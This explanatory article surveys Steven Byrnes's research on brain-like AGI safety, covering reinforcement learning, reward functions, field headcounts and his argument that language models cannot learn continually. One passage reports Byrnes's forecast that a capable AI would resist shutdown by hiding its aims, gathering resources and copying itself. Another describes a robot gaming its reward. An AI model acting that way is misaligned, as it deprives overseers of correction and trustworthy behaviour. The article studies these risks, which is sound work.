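# Brain-Like AGI Safety: The Case for Aligning a Kind of AI That Few Researchers Study

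## Brain-like AGI and the alignment problem

Brain-like AGI safety is a small branch of AI alignment, the field that studies how to give an AI the aims its designers want it to have. It concerns a kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI), not yet invented, that would use the main learning and motivation principles of the human brain. Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the nonprofit Astera Institute, is the most prominent author on the subject and explained it in a series of 15 posts, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). Most alignment researchers instead study language models, which are neural networks that companies train first to predict text and then to follow instructions, reason and act.

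Much of the series is about which reward function programmers should give a brain-like AGI. This function is the rule in the source code that sets how much reward the AI gets at each moment, and programmers can write any rule they like. Byrnes argues that the wrong rule will produce an AI that is callously indifferent to human welfare, and that nobody yet knows a right one.

### What Byrnes means by AGI

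Byrnes reserves the word AGI for an AI that can figure things out and carry out long, open-ended projects the way capable people and groups do. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (January 2026) gives the example of an AI that could write a business plan, found the company and grow it over several years to revenue of $1 billion a year, without any human intervention. Byrnes judged that the language models of the day fell far short of this. If people were like those models, Byrnes wrote, they could do narrow parts of running a company, but other intelligent beings, such as angels, would have to keep assigning the tasks and putting the project back on track.

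A high score on a very hard exam does not prove that an AI has general intelligence. Byrnes thinks that many admirers of language models mistake "book smarts" for intelligence as a whole, which also includes charm, planning and persistence. "General" also does not mean able to solve every problem, since no algorithm can do that. People reached the moon by inventing the science and machines they lacked, without an evolved capacity for it like the one birds have for building nests.

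Another of Byrnes's posts, *What do I mean by artificial general intelligence*, contrasts the AI that most people picture, a tool that humans use, with an agent or team of agents that takes the initiative. In its example, a cheap household robot can already do laundry and make coffee if a person operates it by remote control, but the software to replace that person is missing. An ordinary person needs only a few hours of practice to operate the robot, and humans have basically the same design as they did 100,000 years ago.

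Others define AGI differently, often more loosely. METR, which evaluates AI models, has collected several definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is nearly as demanding as Byrnes's test. A 2023 Google DeepMind paper describes five levels, and the lowest, "Emerging AGI", includes chatbots such as ChatGPT. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman expressed much the same view. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

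The disagreement over whether AGI exists is therefore partly about what the term means. Byrnes does not try to define an exact threshold for AGI, and has never found it useful to do so. Brain-like algorithms count as AGI by definition, because they can do every intelligent thing that people and societies can do.

### Learning from reward, by imitation and on the job

A robot can learn to put away the toys on a playroom floor through reinforcement learning (RL), which is learning by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward. (Gureckis Lab's *Intro to RL*, a course text, describes a similar robot.) The robot tries movements, a program returns a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the robot's software to make movements that led to high numbers more likely. The rule that determines the number is called the reward function, and here it might give one point each time a toy lands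 in the toy box. Animals also have a reward function, in circuits that make pain bad and eating when hungry good.

Counting toys is easy to automate, but the count doesn't quite measure what the owner wants. A robot that empties the box onto the floor and refills it will collect more points than one that tidies up once and stops. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. Byrnes doubts that any principled line separates such loopholes from the clever, unforeseen solutions that make reinforcement learning attractive.

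The robot described so far has to act in order to learn. In model-based reinforcement learning, it also has a model that predicts the results of its actions, for example that a box will slide if pushed. An actor-critic system adds an actor, which proposes a plan, such as picking up the bear before the blocks, and a critic, which scores the plan so that the system can drop a bad one before the robot moves.

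The critic's scores come from experience. A standard method, temporal-difference learning, corrects the score V of a situation s after each step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the situation that follows, γ discounts later rewards and α sets the size of the correction. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, let all scores start at 0, and let each toy be a separate task that ends when the toy is in the box. Twice, the robot starts with a toy in its gripper above the box and drops it in, earning one point each time. The score of that starting situation rises to 0.5 and then to 0.75. Next the robot starts with a toy on the floor and lifts it over the box. The score of "toy on the floor, within reach" rises from 0 to about 0.34 before the robot earns a point for this toy, because the situation that followed already had a score of 0.75. Value spreads backward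 from the reward to the steps that lead up to it. Byrnes describes a similar process in people, in which reinforcement learning turns hunger into a wish to go to a particular restaurant for lunch, and planning turns that wish into a walk to the bus.

Imitation learning does not use a reward. Engineers record many hours of people tidying rooms by remote control, train a network to predict the operator's next movement, and have the robot carry out the predictions. Such a robot puts toys in the box because the people in the recordings did so. Language models get their first and largest round of training the same way, on text. Byrnes insists that people copy one another very differently, and knows of nothing in biology that turns observations into behavior so directly.

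Developers then add reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses tasks whose answers a computer can check. For example, a language model might write the robot's control program. A simulator runs the program and returns 1 if every toy ends up in the box and 0 if not, and training strengthens the kind of reasoning that led to a 1. The method works well for mathematics and software because computers can easily check proofs and code. Byrnes now counts RLVR as part of what "language model" means, so Byrnes's doubts about language models extend to those trained with far more RLVR.

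Now the family moves, and the robot faces new cupboards and a dog. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes continual learning as a system's ability "to keep improving throughout its existence" and notes that most current AI systems do not naturally have it. The robot could adapt in two ways. It could keep a file of notes ("blocks go in the blue drawer") and reread it every morning, while its network stays the same. Or the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned, could change as the robot works.

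In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes counts only learning that changes a model's weights as "real" continual learning. The post distinguishes information, such as the location of a drawer, from knowledge, meaning new ways of thinking about the world that further learning can build on. Its examples of knowledge are AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became an expert at board games by playing against itself, and a person 20 years into a new career. Byrnes writes that no set of notes would let a 15-year-old skip the two decades it takes to become a world expert. Several researchers who replied to the post think a language model's own notes might do more than Byrnes allows.

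### What makes an AGI brain-like

Byrnes observes that some set of ingredients in the human brain and its surroundings gives people general intelligence. An AGI is brain-like if its code uses similar ingredients and can do the same kinds of things for the same underlying reasons. Researchers might work out these ingredients from neuroscience or discover them independently, and the AGI would be brain-like either way.

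In practice, a system counts as brain-like mainly if it is an actor-critic model-based reinforcement learner in a broad sense. Byrnes expects such a system to have more in common with the programs that learned Atari games and Go in the 2010s than with the language models of the 2020s. It would match existing methods only loosely, however, because reward in textbook reinforcement learning usually depends on the state of the world and the action taken, while in Byrnes's account the brain's rewards also depend on what the animal is thinking. Finer details of the network matter less to the definition because safety depends more on what a system learns to pursue than on how efficiently it learns.

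A brain-like AGI need not simulate neurons or be conscious, and it differs from whole-brain emulation, which copies a particular person's brain into software. It need not have a body either, although it must have some way to act, if only by choosing which book to open and at what page. Byrnes gives the example of Christopher Nolan (1965–2009), an acclaimed author and poet who had quadriplegia all his life. If some bodily signal did turn out to matter for intelligence, programmers could supply a virtual version.

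Such an AI would not necessarily want what people want. Byrnes divides the brain into a large part that learns within a lifetime and a small part, built by the genome, that supplies the drives and rewards. Engineers could reproduce the learning but replace the drives with something quite different. If they used the toy-counting rule, the result would be an intelligent agent that cares about toys in boxes. An AI with no reward at all would have no aims. Byrnes notes that if the reward function of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to plan, always returned zero, the program would produce random outputs forever and never start pursuing justice. He expects "radically nonhuman motivations" by default.

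Byrnes sorts possible future AGIs into three categories: brain-like systems, systems like today's leading models, and everything else. The categories can overlap. Someone in 1870 guessing how humans would fly might have proposed a machine like a bird, one like an airship, or something else, and each guess would have been partly right. The Wright brothers learned a great deal from soaring birds but left out the flapping, and they used propellers, as airships did, along with much that was new. Byrnes thinks all three kinds of AGI are likely enough to prepare for, works almost entirely on the first, and is glad that others work on the rest.

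### The alignment problem for such a system

Byrnes defines the technical alignment problem as the challenge of building an AGI that really has the motivations its programmers intended. The definition does not specify which motivations those should be. Some researchers want an AI that always tries to do what its supervisor wants, but Byrnes would also call an AI aligned if its designers meant it to care only about inventing a better solar cell, and it did. Safety is separate because it concerns what the AI does, not what it is trying to do. An AGI is safe if its behavior causes no catastrophe by its designers' standards. The builders' good intentions are not enough to ensure either alignment or safety, just as the Chernobyl disaster happened even though nobody there wanted a runaway chain reaction.

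Programmers who use reinforcement learning already have a way to deal with unwanted behavior. When the robot starts emptying the toy box for extra points, they switch it off, change the reward function or the training, and try again. Byrnes expects this cycle to work well for years and then fail, perhaps irreversibly. An AI that is good enough at planning will treat a likely shutdown as an obstacle, and it might hide its aims, gather resources and copy itself elsewhere. Until an AI reaches that level, its developers could keep producing better demonstrations and larger profits without making any progress on alignment.

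Continual learning makes the problem harder because an AGI keeps learning after it is deployed. Programmers can design the environment where it is first trained, but not the world where it later works. Byrnes compares the programmers to parents whose grown children move to a distant city and find that other habits suit them better.

This argument concerns a machine that does not exist, and no experiment has tested it directly. Byrnes attributes the danger to strong preferences about the distant future, which give an agent reason to gather power now. He does not claim that every powerful AI must turn on its makers. People have such preferences mixed with others, and human societies have still developed science and a global economy. A brain-like AGI might have a similar mixture, but nobody knows how to produce it on purpose.

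Byrnes compares work on the safety of brain-like AGI to work on earthquake safety, where people prepare for earthquakes because they expect them, not because they like them. Readers often assume that someone who devotes a career to the safety of brain-like AGI must be eager to see it built. Byrnes thinks that it will probably kill everyone, and adds that readers who reject this forecast have just as much reason to want the technical problems solved.

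### How the series developed

Byrnes was blogging about AGI safety as a hobby in 2019 and has worked on the same threat ever since. In *My AGI safety research*, a review of 2025, Byrnes argues that human intelligence rests on a large and fairly uniform learning algorithm centered on the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Byrnes also argues that this algorithm is more powerful than language models, and that although nobody yet knows how it works, someone will eventually decode or reinvent it, leading to AGI and then superintelligence. The next edition, published on December 4 (Byrnes, 2026), repeated the argument with only minor updates.

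The 15 posts appeared in 2022. Posts 2 to 7 cover neuroscience, and posts 8 to 15 apply it to AGI safety and end with a list of open problems. When Byrnes announced the last post in *"Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety" series just finished*, he argued that understanding the brain well enough to build a brain-like AGI is dramatically easier than understanding it completely. The Astera Institute has supported the work since August 2022. In 2025, after several people said they could not put blog posts in a bibliography, Byrnes turned the series into a 200-page document and posted it on a preprint server.

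Byrnes has kept revising the text. The January 2026 revision added the account of how the cycle of switching off and trying again breaks down, a warning against relying on interpretability (the study of what happens inside trained networks), and a call for research on designing reward functions. It also added a section on why the fairly obedient language models of recent years had not solved the problem for other kinds of AI. In June 2026 Byrnes rewrote the passages on how the brain scores its own thoughts, what "model-based" means and where a person's deepest desires come from, and added the comparison with earthquakes.

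## Why work on a path that few others study

In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes gives a diplomatic and an undiplomatic answer to people who ask why he doesn't study language models. The diplomatic answer is that AGI, by his definition, does not exist yet, so nobody knows for sure what kind of algorithm it will use. He argues that safety researchers should hedge by preparing for several kinds, and far fewer of them are preparing for brain-like AGI than for language models. The undiplomatic answer is his guess that language models will become ever more amazing tools, but never "a new intelligent species that could run the world by itself".

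A person can accept the diplomatic answer and reject the undiplomatic one, because hedging requires only a real chance that AGI will be brain-like. Someone who thinks language models are the more likely route can still grant that chance. In *Foom & Doom 1*, published in June 2025, Byrnes imagines a reader who expects language models to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every domain, and who therefore sees no point in hearing about anything else. Byrnes himself hedges in the other direction, writing that he could be wrong about language models and does not want to discourage anyone from preparing for superintelligent ones.

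### How lopsided the field is

Byrnes estimates, from impression rather than a survey, that more than 95% of the people who work on AI alignment, safety and governance think of language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. He names organizations where he thinks nearly everyone holds this view, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He once opened the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and scrolled past 20 posts before he found one that did not concern today's language models or assume that they would scale to superintelligence. Many in this group agree, when asked directly, that AI algorithms might change a great deal, but Byrnes finds that they answer any other question about the future as if they expect no such change.

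Byrnes had already described this pattern in 2023, in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*. He wrote about researchers who said transformative AI was at least 50% likely to come from something quite unlike language models, but who worked and talked as if that chance were zero. His charitable explanation is that AI built from language models deserves attention first because it would arrive sooner and is easier to work on. His uncharitable explanation is that some people don't believe what they say.

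Byrnes puts unusually high odds, well over 50%, on AGI that is brain-like enough for his introductory series to matter. A commenter who criticized *Foom & Doom 1* at length would not put most of the probability on brain-like AGI even if AGI turned out to be very different from language models.

By two recent estimates, few people work on this path. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents work on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. It lists only one person, Byrnes, under brain-like AGI safety. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) puts that number at one to five. It estimates that more than 500 people, mostly at the companies that build language models, work on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting those models by training on their outputs.

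*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* bases its rough estimates on staff pages, LinkedIn and published work, but the final figures rely on what its author calls an intuitive guess. Several readers thought the totals were too low, and one calculated from earlier revisions that the true number might be 50% to 100% higher. Readers were most surprised by the low figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so a correction would probably increase the imbalance. Byrnes guesses that funding is similarly uneven, with technical alignment research unrelated to language models getting well under 1% of the roughly $150 million a year that funders spend on AGI safety, though he thinks people with good ideas have a decent chance of getting some of that money.

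### What one more researcher is worth

A short formula shows how far the diplomatic answer goes without the undiplomatic one:

value of one more researcher = p × t ÷ n

Here p is the probability that AGI will take a given path. Tractability, t, is how much safety progress a given percentage increase in staff would bring, and n is the number of people already working on the path. Dividing by n accounts for diminishing returns. If every doubling of the staff brings the same amount of progress, then progress grows as t × ln(n), and one more person adds about t ÷ n.

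Suppose a skeptic gives language models an 80% chance of becoming AGI and splits the other 20% evenly between brain-like AGI and everything else. Let 600 people work on language models and three on brain-like AGI, and let the two kinds of work be equally tractable. One more researcher is then worth 0.8 ÷ 600, or about 0.0013, on language models and 0.1 ÷ 3, or about 0.033, on brain-like AGI. The neglected path wins by a factor of 25, although the skeptic thinks it eight times less likely. (The slope slightly overstates the effect of adding a whole person to a team of three. The exact factor is 22.)

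The headcounts in this example are close to the published estimates, but the probabilities and tractabilities are only illustrations, and the table varies them. A ratio above 1 favors work on brain-like AGI over work on language models.

| Case | Probability, brain-like / language models | Tractability of brain-like work, relative to language-model work | People, brain-like / language models | Ratio of values |
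|---|---|---|---|---|
| The skeptic above | 10% / 80% | 1 | 3 / 600 | 25 |
| Odds nearer to Byrnes's | 60% / 20% | 1 | 3 / 600 | 600 |
| Harder problem | 10% / 80% | 1/10 | 3 / 600 | 2.5 |
| Much harder problem | 10% / 80% | 1/50 | 3 / 600 | 0.5 |
| Harder problem, less likely path | 2% / 80% | 1/10 | 3 / 600 | 0.5 |
| Reinforcement learning groups counted as brain-like | 10% / 80% | 1 | 32 / 571 | 2.2 |

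If work on brain-like AGI and work on language models are equally tractable, the skeptic's conclusion reverses only if the probability of brain-like AGI is below 0.4%. If that probability is 10%, the conclusion reverses when brain-like work is less than 1/25 as tractable. The conclusion therefore depends a great deal on tractability, and less than it seems to on one's view of language models.

Byrnes's account of tractability is discouraging. At the end of 2025 he had two general plans for aligning a brain-like AGI. He had been thinking about both since at least 2022, and judged that both had severe problems that might have no solution. His goals for 2026 included possibly proving that no solution exists. He finds neuroscience much easier than alignment, because a question about the brain certainly has an answer and already has a great deal of experimental evidence bearing on it. Alignment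 research on a machine that nobody has built has neither advantage, whereas people who study language models can run experiments on real ones today. A tractability of one tenth is easy to believe, and one fiftieth is not absurd.

The count of three people may also be too low. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists three university groups, with 29 people in total, under the safety of reinforcement learning. Since a brain-like AGI would also be a reinforcement learner, some of what these groups find may apply to it. If all of it did, the path would have 32 people instead of three, and the factor of 25 would shrink to about 2. Work on language models would then be the better choice if work on brain-like AGI were modestly less tractable.

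The formula also assumes that a handful of people can make progress. A reply posted under the same headcount gives as extreme examples the Apollo program, which about 400,000 people worked on, and the law of gravitation, which one person worked out. If aligning a brain-like AGI is more like Apollo, a fourth researcher adds almost nothing, and it would make sense to recruit hundreds at once.

### The slot marked "reward function"

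Even a correct answer has to get from a blog post into the source code of an AGI that other people are building. Byrnes imagines those people some years from now, well on their way to inventing brain-like AGI. Their code has a slot labeled "reward function", and they don't know what to put in it. Trial and error works well at first. If they notice in time that it has stopped being safe, they search the literature for a reward function that still works and a matching training environment. Byrnes wants that literature to be "full of clear explanations and viable ideas". He considers this very important, but grants that many unrelated things could still go wrong.

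For the plan to work, the reward function must have a large effect on what the AI ends up wanting, and programmers must be free to choose it. Both are close to being true by definition if the AGI is brain-like. Four other conditions are much less certain:

- Researchers find a good reward function before anyone needs it.
- The developers recognize the danger while they can still act.
- They look for help and find the right work.
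- They use it, even if it costs them time or performance.

Byrnes gives reasons to worry about the last three. He doubts that for-profit companies will ever be under immediate economic pressure to do the most important kind of alignment research. He expects that once the method is known, tens of thousands of people and groups will be able to train such an AI, so persuading a few large companies would not be enough. He also observes that nearly everyone he can think of who is trying to replace language models with something more powerful already describes the work in terms that suggest safety, such as "controllability" or "robustness". He thinks most of them are sincere but mistaken. Developers who believe their design is already safe have little reason to look for a reward function.

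The skeptic's calculation can take these conditions into account. If each of the four has a 60% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, all four hold about 13% of the time, and the factor of 25 falls to about 3. If each has a 40% chance, all four hold less than 3% of the time, and the calculation favors work on language models. The break-even point is about 45% each. The calculation is harsh on Byrnes's case because it treats safety research on language models as certain to reach its users. Still, that research is done much closer to its users. At most of the big AI companies, the people who do iterative alignment belong to the teams that train the models and can apply a good idea themselves.

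### Starting before the system exists

Byrnes grants that there is a good case for waiting. AGI safety research will be easier when people know more about AGI, and easier still when they have code to test. His series gives three reasons to start now anyway.

Early on, researchers can still influence which work gets done first. Byrnes's impression is that neuroscientists have written thousands of papers on how the brain learns from rewards, and almost none on how it determines what to reward. If that continues, engineers may learn how to build a powerful learner long before anyone knows what to reward it for. A few more laboratories working on the brain's innate drives could change that order, but only if they begin before researchers understand the learning algorithm.

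Nobody knows how long the safety research will take, either. Byrnes spent years on a sketch of how human social instincts might work, which he finished at the end of 2024. He then set out to apply it to alignment and found the work far slower. After 12 months he had learned many things but was still in what he called "waist-deep mud". Adding people later may not make up for a late start if each step depends on the one before.

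Reaching agreement is also slow. Byrnes imagines advocates complaining that they and their predecessors, going back to Alan Turing, warned about AGI for 75 years and that almost nobody listened until there were language models for everyone to see. Even among specialists, according to Byrnes, practically everyone who works on AGI safety, himself included, thinks that many of the others are working on projects that would make matters worse if they succeeded. A good reward function would need support from developers who currently disagree about whether there is a problem.

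The headcounts describe the field today, but if language models stop short of AGI, many of the people who study them will presumably look for other work. If 100 researchers have joined the brain-like path by the time it matters, the skeptic's ratio drops from 25 to 0.75, and a researcher today might do more good working on language models. Byrnes answers that newcomers would have too little time, because he expects brain-like AI to go from looking irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years at most. The critical commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* argues that the transition will be slower, with weaker and more expensive versions appearing first. A reader who agrees has less reason to start now.

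Byrnes cares less about when AGI arrives than about how fast that transition happens. He thinks people should plan both for AGI in five years and for AGI in 25, and points out that they routinely plan 25 years ahead when they build infrastructure or save for retirement.

### What could make the work useless or harmful

Research on the safety of brain-like AGI might be wasted, because nobody can test such a machine. Byrnes replies that researchers can study human brains now, and that brains provide at least some evidence about a brain-like AGI. He also wants to work out which parts of a plan people could test in advance. Researchers can learn from experiments on animals and people how a drive such as compassion works in a brain, but not what the same drive would do in a machine that thinks much faster than the people around it. Byrnes counts that among his biggest worries about copying human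 instincts.

Early work might also assume the wrong design, though Byrnes's definition of brain-like AGI leaves most details open, and someone will have to choose a reward function for any system that fits it. A mixed design would be a bigger problem. The critical comment under *Foom & Doom 1* points out that developers could get useful results sooner by combining a brain-like method with language models, or by giving it far more imitation learning than people get. Such a system would get some of its behavior from human examples, so a theory that traces its motives to the reward function would explain only part of what it does.

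A more troubling possibility is that the research makes AGI arrive sooner. Byrnes hopes to make brain-like AGI safe by understanding the brain, but the same understanding might help someone build it. He takes this risk seriously enough to keep some of his ideas to himself. In 2023 he explained that he had theories about what powerful AI requires and what language models lack. He reasoned that withholding them would do no harm if they were wrong, and that publishing them could bring AGI a little closer before anyone was ready if they were right. He asked other AI researchers to keep such insights out of public papers and code, and asked their managers not to tie pay, hiring or promotion to open publication. He noted that companies in most other industries publish far less, and gave SpaceX as an example. He did not expect the appeal to delay AGI by much.

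The same concern led Byrnes to think that a pause on training very large models would probably do more harm than good. If AGI will come from something quite different, the obstacle is a missing algorithm rather than a shortage of computing power, and a pause might lead researchers to spend more of their effort on algorithms.

Byrnes does publish a great deal, however, including the neuroscience in his series. He accepts that some disclosures help safety more than they speed up AGI, and this seems more likely to be true of work on what an AI should be rewarded for than of work on how the cortex learns. But work on rewards may also make AGI more capable, because a reward function can supply intellectual curiosity, which Byrnes lists among the things that could make a brain-like AGI more capable than people. Outsiders also cannot judge the reasons he keeps secret. This weakens the undiplomatic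 answer but not the diplomatic one, which uses only public information.

Finally, language models might reach AGI first. Byrnes concedes that if they do so within five years, his work is moot. This possibility is already part of the skeptic's 80% in the calculation, and a hedge is not expected to help in the cases it does not cover. His work might still be of some use even then, since language models could invent a brain-like successor, and somebody would have to decide what to put in its reward function. Byrnes said in 2025 that he did not expect language models to find the new method on their own, and compared them to earlier research aids such as PyTorch, a programming library for machine learning. But he also said that he was not sure he cared who found it, because the problem he works on begins once the method has been found.

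## The claim that language models will not become AGI

Byrnes guesses that language models will never run the world by themselves, but he isn't predicting that they will soon stop improving. He encouraged that misreading in 2023 by calling people who share his view "LLM-plateau-ists". In a note added to that post in June 2026, he said he still basically stood by the post but regretted the word "plateau", which he blamed on sloppy thinking.

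The note compares language models to chess engines. Stockfish, a leading chess program, keeps getting stronger. Its 2026 version easily beats the 2024 version, which easily beats the 2023 version. Yet no chess engine is about to take over the world. Chess engines have plateaued only in the sense that they would never score above 50% on a test that is half chess puzzles and half sports trivia.

Byrnes's corrected claim is that language models will always be bad at certain things, and that these things matter enough to keep the models from ever becoming transformative AI, whether or not they keep getting better at others. The claim covers language models as companies now build them, even with much more RLVR, bigger networks, better data and more time to reason. He would also bet that such models could not take over the world or kill everyone, but he finds it hard to be sure.

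This version is harder to test than the old one. A plateau would show up as a flat line on a graph, but the new claim could be true however many lines keep rising, as long as language models still lack something important. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) criticizes skeptics who respond to each new feat by saying that nobody ever doubted it, and then name another feat that would really change their minds. Byrnes can avoid this criticism only by saying in advance what language models will lack. He names the ability to keep building new knowledge on top of old.

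### What Byrnes has argued and what he has only asserted

Byrnes has never published a full case that language models will not become AGI, and he does not plan to. He has discussed parts of it in scattered posts and comments, and has given much more support for some parts than for others.

| Claim | Support that Byrnes has published |
|---|---|
| Language models get most of their ability from imitation | Brief arguments elsewhere; he does not hold the view very strongly |
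| Imitation learning cannot produce a continual learner | A full argument, in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* |
| RLVR cannot produce one either, if the weights then stay fixed | He says that it follows from the same argument |
| A model cannot work fluently with many new, interlocking concepts that it has only in its context window | A thought experiment and some indirect observations |
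| A closed group of language models cannot invent useful concepts and train them into its own weights | A short argument about accumulating mistakes |
| Language models will never become AGI | No complete argument |

The last claim explains Byrnes's choice of work, but it does not follow from the others. He warned readers of the continual-learning post not to conclude from it that language models can't scale to superintelligence.

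One reader of Byrnes's June note objected that nobody should care whether language models in their original form become AGI, because companies will obviously add reinforcement learning in a huge variety of environments, including some that demand long conceptual reasoning. The reader guessed that reinforcement learning took about 20% of the computing power used to train current models, and imagined a future in which it takes 80% or 95%. Byrnes replied that his claim covers such models too, and that anyone who expects enough reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to produce an AI that could take over the world disagrees with him.

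That reply clarifies his claim but gives no reason to believe it. Elsewhere he argues that RLVR depends on something outside the model, such as a proof checker, to tell good answers from bad ones. People invented mathematics long before proof checkers existed, so he concludes that they must have some other way to make progress.

### Copying a learner with fixed weights

The continual-learning post describes a thought experiment with two programs. The first is a deep Q network, a reinforcement learner that DeepMind built in 2013 to play Atari games. It starts playing *Breakout* with random weights and improves over a million steps, because its training code keeps changing those weights. The second is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models. Engineers train it on a record of the first program's games to predict each move, then freeze its weights and let it play.

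The transformer can copy good moves that it has seen. Over another ten million moves, the deep Q network would keep improving until it played far better than anything in the record, but Byrnes thinks the transformer would not.

His reason is that training a transformer can find far fewer algorithms than an ideal imitator could. With unlimited computing power, an ideal imitator could search through every algorithm, find the deep Q network's own code and run it. Training a transformer searches only the algorithms that a transformer can compute in a forward pass, meaning one run from the input through all the layers to the next output, and settles on the one that comes closest to the target. To keep improving as the deep Q network does, a network that never changes would have to work out the effect of millions of changes to a different network, each of which depends on the ones before it. Byrnes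 thinks the only practical way to find out what those changes lead to is to make them, and a program that does so is running the original learning algorithm rather than imitating it.

He applies the same reasoning to people. A language model can imitate a man as he is today or as he would be after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. But it can't imitate the month of learning, at least not in a way that would extend to someone who spends years building a field that nobody has written about.

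Byrnes concedes that within a single context window, a model with fixed weights can imitate a small number of learning steps. He therefore grants that future language models might match what a sealed building full of human geniuses could do in one minute. After 100 years, the geniuses would come out with entirely new sciences and schools of philosophy, but he thinks language models with fixed weights would not.

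Several readers accepted Byrnes's conclusion but thought he had attributed it to the wrong cause. One pointed out that a transformer with D layers can carry out only about D steps of learning in a forward pass, whether or not it was trained by imitation. A network that carried a large internal state from one moment to the next might do better. Another reader tested this on a small scale. A network with such a state learned to imitate a standard method for choosing among slot machines over 50 rounds, and kept learning sensibly up to round 100. But that method only has to keep track of a few averages, so the result is weak evidence about a learner with millions of weights. Byrnes accepts that a big enough state could work in principle but doubts that training would ever produce a network that uses it correctly.

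Some researchers claim to have done what Byrnes calls impossible. They train a transformer on the learning history of a reinforcement learner, a technique called algorithm distillation, and report that the transformer has learned how to learn. Byrnes read three papers on the subject and thinks the researchers mistake learning about a task for learning how to learn. If you watch a friend spend an hour finding a monster's weak point in a video game, you can then beat the monster in five minutes, but only because you have learned about the monster. A reader offered a counterexample in which the transformer's score rose much faster than the reinforcement learner's, but later agreed that the transformer had probably been shown the reinforcement learner's better games from later in training.

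### A model that has never seen a matrix

A frozen *Breakout* player differs greatly from a language model that can consult a library, so Byrnes uses another thought experiment for that case. A language model is trained on text that excludes linear algebra and everything that depends on it. It is then given one or more linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asked difficult questions whose answers are not in the books. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model will fail.

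Linear algebra is the mathematics of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Most sentences in a linear algebra textbook link one unfamiliar idea to another. For example, an eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only stretches or shrinks, and a student can't understand that definition without knowing how a matrix multiplies a vector. Human students come to understand the book after a few weeks because their brains change as they read, and their notes matter much less. Byrnes argues that if a student could send her notes back in time to herself before the course, she would still need weeks to learn the subject.

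A transformer processes text through a fixed number of layers in each forward pass. Information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so layer 5 can use the output of layer 4 but not that of layer 6. If understanding a textbook's account of eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, the model has to work through all three, starting with matrices, before it runs out of layers. It then writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, and the next pass starts again at layer 1 with the same weights. Byrnes says the model therefore begins that pass with no more understanding of the textbook than it had before.

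Nobody has run this experiment, but Byrnes thinks three observations fit his prediction. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, as they would if models handled concepts from training well and new ones badly. Some people who do very original work report that models get confused and fall back on familiar ideas. Models also do worse in peculiar private codebases, where many parts interact in ways nobody has described on the internet.

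All three observations also fit a milder view, in which models are worse with unfamiliar concepts than with familiar ones but could improve with practice. The experiment would be much more informative than any of the three.

### Written reasoning and better notes

The most persistent critic in the post's comments argued that written reasoning removes the limit on serial steps. A model writes a token, reads it back in and continues, so what the upper layers computed on one pass can reach the lower layers on the next. With 100 layers and 10,000 tokens of reasoning, a model could in principle take a million steps in a row. But only one token passes from the top of the network to the bottom each time. If the model chooses from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is about 17 bits, a tiny fraction of the information in its upper layers.

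The critic thought that this might be enough, because a clever model could write an explanation of matrices suited to how its own lower layers process text, and later passes could quickly take in the idea and build on it. Byrnes answered that such an explanation would be like any other textbook page. Plenty of textbooks already explain that a matrix describes a transformation of space, and if no textbook can get eigenvectors across in a single pass, a page the model wrote itself can't either. He accepts that a model could, in a trivial sense, compute anything by mechanically following written rules, as a computer does, but he doesn't think real models could do research that way.

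The critic replied that reinforcement learning could train a model to write useful explanations, try several versions and notice when it had not understood one. He admitted that current models are bad at this and that the training would be inefficient, but added that people took a long time to develop linear algebra too. The disagreement had narrowed to whether some text exists that would teach a capable model the subject, and whether training could find it. Byrnes's argument makes that seem difficult but does not show that it is impossible, because the model may not need to understand the whole subject in a single pass if each pass only has to get the next small step right.

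*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay that defends the use of notes, describes how such training could work. After each task, the model writes short memories, which stay in its context window, and longer documentation, which it can look up. A fresh copy of the model then uses them on more tasks. As a rough guess, 89% of those tasks would be similar to the first, 10% quite different and 1% the same task again. The reward is the combined performance of all the copies, minus a penalty for long memories. Nobody had tested the scheme when the essay appeared.

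The essay also estimates how long such a system could run before it has no room for new memories. Suppose a model has room for a million tokens and needs half of it for the task at hand. If it completes ten tasks a day and keeps 1,000 tokens of memories from each, the other half fills up in 50 days. By then, the essay argues, the company will have released a better model, which can compress the old memories and carry on.

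This would be enough for many jobs. But the essay concedes that the memories supply only information, and that real gains in intelligence require the next model. Byrnes makes nearly the same distinction between information and knowledge. The two sides disagree about whether an AI needs to gain knowledge on the job if its developers replace it every few months.

### Changing the weights

Developers could instead change the weights while the model is in use. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a news article from early 2026, explains why this is hard. When a network learns something new, the changes overwrite what it knew before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A common workaround, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights alone and adds a small set of new ones. The article compares this to putting a sticky note in a cookbook, and says that turning the cookbook into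 a motorcycle repair manual would take an unwieldy number of notes.

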